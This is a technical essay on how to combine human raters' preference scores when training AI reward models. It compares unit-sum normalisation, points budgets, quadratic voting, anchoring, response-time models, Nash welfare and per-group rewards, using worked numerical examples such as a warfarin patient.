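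One rater's scores contain some information about how strongly that rater holds different preferences. If a rater scores two medical answers 60 points apart and two limericks 10 points apart, the medical answers probably matter about six times as much to that rater, assuming they use the slider the same way for both. Comparing that rater with someone else requires outside evidence, such as knowing that one of them takes warfarin.

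Raters' scores may not even be a linear function of their utilities. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the second a higher numerical value. A linear function with a positive slope preserves the order of the options, so it can't fit both the choice and the numbers.

### What the measured offsets mean for unit-sum

The case for dividing by the sum is strongest if raters' scales differ only by a constant factor. The sparing rater in the first example might halve or quarter every score, and dividing by the total undoes that exactly. If this were the main difference between raters, those with steep slopes would also have high averages, but in PRISM the correlation between slope and offset is only 0.09. A rater's total is therefore a poor guide to how widely they spread their scores. For example, one rater may score two responses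 at 90 and 10 while another scores them at 60 and 40. Both totals are 100, so unit-sum normalisation leaves the first rater's gap four times as large as the second's.

Unit-sum weights depend on raters' offsets, which vary a great deal. If the average rater's mean score is 50, a rater one standard deviation above average has a mean of about 61, and one a standard deviation below has a mean of about 39. If both score the same number of responses, dividing each rater's scores by their sum makes a point from the harsher rater count for about 1.55 times as much as a point from the more lenient one. For raters two standard deviations above and below average, the ratio is about 2.5.

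This difference in scale is enough for unit-sum normalisation to change the winner. Suppose the harsher rater scores A at 54 and B at 24, and the more generous one scores A at 43 and B at 79. B wins on raw scores by 103 to 97, and the generous rater also has the larger gap between A and B, at 36 points against 30. After dividing each score by that rater's total, A wins by 1.04 to 0.96.

This extra weight is hard to justify on any reading of the offsets. If a low average is only a habit, the harsher rater should not have more influence than anyone else. If a high average means that the rater really is content with most answers, unit-sum penalises them for it. In PRISM a high average may also come from asking easy questions, which is no reason to discount anybody's view. The effect on large groups should be small, however. With men and women in about equal numbers, 1.8% of the variance amounts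 to a difference of roughly three points in their average scores, and so about 6% in their average weight.

Correcting the offsets by subtracting each rater's own average makes every total zero, so the scores cannot then be divided by their sum. Moving everyone's average to 50 instead avoids this, but if all raters score the same number of responses, their totals are then equal, and dividing by the sum has no effect on the ranking.

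## Ways to pool raters without fixing everyone's total

More scores of the same kind won't show whether a rater cares more or just uses more of the slider. Developers can instead ask raters for different information, or pool the scores they already have by a rule that depends less on each rater's scale.

### Points budgets

Under a points budget, each rater divides a fixed total of, say, 100 points among the responses. Raters can see the trade-off and decide whether to concentrate their points, which makes it easier to defend the result as giving everyone an equal say. But the arithmetic is the same as in unit-sum normalisation, so a rater whose favourite response appears alongside a paraphrase of it still has to split points between the two.

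A budget that covers many prompts is more useful, because raters can spend more where they care more. Suppose each rater has 100 points for 50 prompts. The patient on warfarin spends 60 of them on the response with the drug warning. The other raters care about all 50 prompts equally, so each spends 2 points on the friendlier response. It takes 31 of them to outvote the patient. The method still assumes that the whole set of prompts matters equally to everyone, though no longer that each prompt does. Raters also need to know which prompts are coming before they start spending.

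Raters who understand the rule may not spread their points in this way, for the same reason as under cumulative voting. If a rater has three times as much at stake on one prompt as on another, and each point is equally likely to change either result, the rater does best by putting all 100 points on the first. Quadratic voting, a scheme from economics, removes this incentive by charging the square of the number of votes: one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, the rater does best by casting about 9.5 votes on the first prompt and 3.2 on the second, which matches the stakes. Raters who each spend 100 credits have the same sum of squared votes.

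### Anchors with an agreed meaning

PRISM's slider ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and each participant decided what those words meant. A developer could instead define 0 as an answer that would put you in hospital and 100 as one you could not improve. On that scale, the patient might give the warning 90 and the friendlier response 0. Someone who takes no medicine might give the same responses 88 and 90. If the scores are added without rescaling, it takes 46 such raters to outweigh the patient. Unlike a common reference set, these anchors need no extra ratings.

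Raters may still interpret the definitions differently. Survey researchers check for this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of cases that every respondent scores on the same scale. If one rater scores a case at 30 and another scores it at 50, the researcher can use the difference to adjust their other scores. This works only if both raters picture the same case and each rater uses the scale the same way for described cases and real responses.

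Anchors, like a reference set, depend on an interpersonal comparison that raters can see and dispute. Here, setting a hospital stay to 0 for everyone treats it as equally bad for everyone.

### Asking the same question twice

When 60 out of 100 raters pick the first of two responses, one answer from each can't separate noise from a real split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which extra questions would. In their model, a rater may prefer either response or have no strict preference, and raters with no strict preference toss a fair coin if they have to choose. At least three populations would produce the same 60%:

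| Population | Raters who change their answer when asked again | Raters who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the first response 60% of the time | 48% | 0% |
| 60 always prefer the first and 40 always prefer the second | 0% | 0% |
| 20 always prefer the first and 80 have no preference | 40% | 80% |

In all three populations, two different raters disagree 48% of the time. Subtracting the rate at which raters disagree with themselves, then doubling the result, gives a measure of lasting disagreement, which is 0, 0.96 and 0.16 for the three populations. This measure is the variance of raters' average answers when the two responses are coded as 1 and −1. An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference. A developer needs both kinds of question to measure both lasting disagreement and lack of preference.

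The method assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers their choice will tend to repeat it, which makes a passing preference look stable. The method also measures each pair of responses separately. Saravanan and colleagues' proven guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers to classify one question with 95% confidence, if both quantities are at least 0.1 from the developer's cut-offs. Their simulations used at most 64 per question and still classified the cases reliably.

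Even perfect data of this kind wouldn't show who has more at stake. In the second population, the 60 and the 40 are equally firm, but one side might care ten times as much as the other.

### Two different comparisons from each rater

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each rater by the weights they put on a response's features. It assumes the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. The main version of the model also assumes that raters never make mistakes.

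One comparison per rater is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The developer picks the combinations at random, with every direction equally likely, and records the difference in features whenever a rater chooses the first response. For any one rater, these differences average to a vector in the direction of the rater's weights. Averaging across raters gives the population's average weights, multiplied by a known constant.

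But an average can hide a split between raters. Suppose half the raters want long answers and half want short ones, equally strongly. Every comparison then divides them 50 to 50, as it would if they disagreed about formality instead. Asking each rater two questions can separate these cases. The first offers a long, formal answer or a short, casual one, and the second offers a long, casual answer or a short, formal one. Each rater will pick the same length both times if the disagreement is about length, and the same formality both times if it is about formality.

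Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights. For almost any threshold, so does a single graded comparison, in which the rater says whether they prefer one response by more than that threshold. A developer can then use rules that take inequality into account, such as the average of raters' utilities minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

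Even when the distribution can be identified in principle, estimating it can take many raters. With three comparisons from each rater, the number of raters needed to estimate statistics such as skewness grows roughly with the square of the number of features. With only two comparisons each, the best bound in the paper grows with the eleventh power.

The theorem also depends on a normalisation. Error-free comparisons don't determine the overall size of a rater's weights, so the model scales each rater's weights to make their squares sum to one. If responses vary equally in every direction, this gives every rater the same variance in utility, so it amounts to variance normalisation over a very broad set of responses. Suppose the patient puts a weight of 90 on safety and nothing on tone, while a lukewarm rater puts 2 on tone and nothing on safety. After scaling, both weights are 1, so two lukewarm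 raters can outvote the patient.

### Best-of-three questions

A developer could also show raters three responses and ask for the best. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) treat utilities as jointly normal, so that someone who likes one response may be more likely to like a similar one.

Suppose A and B are two versions of the same answer, C is a different answer, and every pair splits 50 to 50. If the three utilities are independent and equally variable, each response wins a third of the three-way choices. If people's utilities for A and B nearly always rise and fall together, C wins about half and A and B win about a quarter each. The developer can't distinguish these populations using pairwise comparisons, however many they collect. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any given set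 of pairwise results.

The three-way choices supply the missing information because they let us calculate how common each ranking is. For example, the share of people who rank A above B and B above C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B out of all three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these shares determine all the averages and correlations, once we fix the zero and the overall scale by convention.

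Raters' favourites don't show who cares more, because doubling all of one person's utilities leaves that person's favourite the same. The information about strength therefore comes from the assumption that utilities are normally distributed. A population with one patient at serious risk and many nearly indifferent raters would not fit that assumption well.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better, so the time a rater takes may indicate how strong their preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a rater's impression fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the better response at a speed v, which equals the utility gap between the two responses. The rater decides when the impression reaches b or −b. More careful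 raters have a higher b.

The chance of picking the better response is σ(2bv), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2b, so we can estimate only the product bv from choices alone. The average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), which also depends on the ratio b/v.

| | Utility gap v | Boundary b | Picks the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
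| Strong preference, quick to decide | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Weaker preference, more careful | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

If everyone has the same boundary, one timed choice from each anonymous rater is enough to recover the average utility gap. Each choice counts for or against a response, and faster choices count more. When b is 1, a choice made in 0.25 units of time counts as 3.0, one made in 0.5 units as 1.0, and one made in 1 unit as 0.16. The average of these signed weights converges to the average gap. With unlimited data, the distortion is 1, meaning no welfare is lost. For choices without times, Gölz and colleagues proved a lower bound of about 2.5 when β is 5.

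The shared boundary is a strong assumption. If boundaries vary, the estimate of b converges to the lowest one in the population. A careful rater whose true boundary is 2 might take 2 units of time, and a method that assumes a boundary of 1 would count that choice as 0.004, so careful raters would have almost no influence. The model also assumes that everyone has the same amount of randomness. Doubling a rater's gap, boundary and randomness together would not change their choices or times, so the unit of utility again depends on an assumption about how raters compare with one another.

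Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated average preference was about 3.6° from the target, compared with about 6.5° for a standard Bradley-Terry fit. But the target was an average of separate Bradley-Terry fits for each person, which gives more weight to people who choose more consistently. The test therefore doesn't show that response times put different people on one scale. When people rate a chatbot's answers, their response times also include reading time, and the paper's correction for this works only if the delay is the same for everyone.

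*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) makes a weaker assumption. It ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. On simulated data in which raters worked at different speeds, it matched a standard fit while using 61% to 83% as much data. But it never compares times between raters. If one rater takes 2 seconds over medical answers and 8 over limericks, and another takes 4 and 16, the method can show that medical answers matter more to both, but not which rater cares more.

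### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

A developer can also keep the scores and change the rule for combining them. The product rule, or Nash welfare, multiplies the raters' scores. Its ranking of options doesn't depend on any rater's unit, but it does depend on where each rater's zero is.

In the ibuprofen example, the patient values the warning at 90 and the friendlier response at 0. Lukewarm raters value them at 4 and 6, and contented raters at 80 and 82. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to both of the patient's scores, which doesn't change the patient's preferences between lotteries.

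| Patient's scores | Lukewarm raters needed to outvote the patient | Contented raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 100 and 10 | 6 | 94 |
| 180 and 90 | 2 | 29 |

A single zero makes the product zero, so the patient has a veto in the first row. A rater who gave an answer 0 for using an exclamation mark would have the same veto. In the other rows, only the ratio of each rater's two scores matters. A contented rater's ratio is close to 1, so they have little influence, as under unit-sum.

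The product rule favours broad satisfaction, even when that lowers the total. In the example from Halpern and colleagues, one response was worth 2 to everyone, and the other was worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Raising the 3 to 3.2 gives the divisive response the higher sum, but the product rule still ranks it lower, because the geometric mean of 3.2 and 1 is 1.79, which is less than 2. Adding 10 to every utility makes the divisive response win, by 12.05 to 12. The choice of zero therefore also determines how strongly the rule penalises inequality.

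Reward models fitted to comparisons make this worse because each rater's rewards have an arbitrary zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a rule for combining raters' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. That excludes the product and the minimum, so a developer who wants to use either with comparison data has to get the zeros from somewhere else.

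### Separate rewards for separate groups

Some methods avoid merging all raters into one reward. The developer sorts raters by demographics or past choices and trains a reward model for each group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes methods that infer raters' hidden types and train a separate policy for each type at the same time. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) sets up a small test case with 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, a third of whom prefer concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones.

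If users can receive different answers, the developer may never need to compare the groups. Halpern and colleagues mention showing several answers side by side, or choosing the model that best fits a user's stated preferences. The patient could then get the warning while other users get the friendlier response, provided the system knows who takes warfarin. They also mention the concern that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views.

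If everyone must receive the same answer, the scale problem returns. One option is to protect the worst-off group by choosing the response whose lowest group reward is highest. Suppose the first group's reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0, and the second group's scores A at −1 and B at 1. The lowest rewards are −1 for A and 0 for B, so B wins. Adding 3 to all of the second model's rewards fits that group's comparisons equally well, but the lowest rewards are then 2 for A and 0 for B, so A wins.

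The developer could set each group's zero point at the original model's average response and measure gains from there, but the units would still be arbitrary. Suppose A brings gains of 3 and 1 to the two groups, and B brings gains of 1.5 and 2. The rule selects B. But if the second group's choices are half as consistent for the same utility gap, its true gains are twice as large. The gains are then 3 and 2 from A and 1.5 and 4 from B, so the rule should select A. In the simulated test case, the group that wants concise answers and the group that wants detailed ones each follow their preferences 85% of the time, and the technical group does so 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit would turn these rates into reward gaps of 1.73 and 1.39, even if all three groups cared equally.

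The result also depends on how the developer groups the raters. The rule protects a group of ten as much as a group of ten thousand, but it does not protect a patient whom the developer has placed in a large group of raters with weak preferences.

### Five tests

The table compares the main methods. In the first two columns, a rater's preferences stay the same, but the rater scores them in a different unit or from a different zero. "Calibration" means estimating each rater's slope and offset, and "comparison-only methods" means the standard Bradley-Terry fit and Nash learning.

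| Method | Change of unit | Change of zero | Clones | Sparse ratings | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum | No effect | Can change the winner | Can make the copied response lose | Can misrank responses even when raters agree | Stops inflated totals, but rewards putting everything on one response |
| Unit-range | No effect | No effect | No effect, though a new extreme response can change the winner | Can misrank responses even when raters agree | Rewards giving only top and bottom scores |
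| Calibration | Corrects it, given enough scores | Corrects it, given enough scores | Copies can shift the estimated scales | Works if shared responses or a reward model link the raters | Vulnerable unless the developer limits each rater's influence |
| Product rule | No effect | Can change the winner | No effect | Needs every rater's utility for every response | A rater can veto a response by scoring it 0 |
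| Comparison-only methods | No effect, but consistent raters can count for more | No effect | Can change a Bradley-Terry ranking; exact copies don't affect Nash learning | Need few answers per rater, but lose much of the strength of preferences | False rankings can pay when there are three or more responses |
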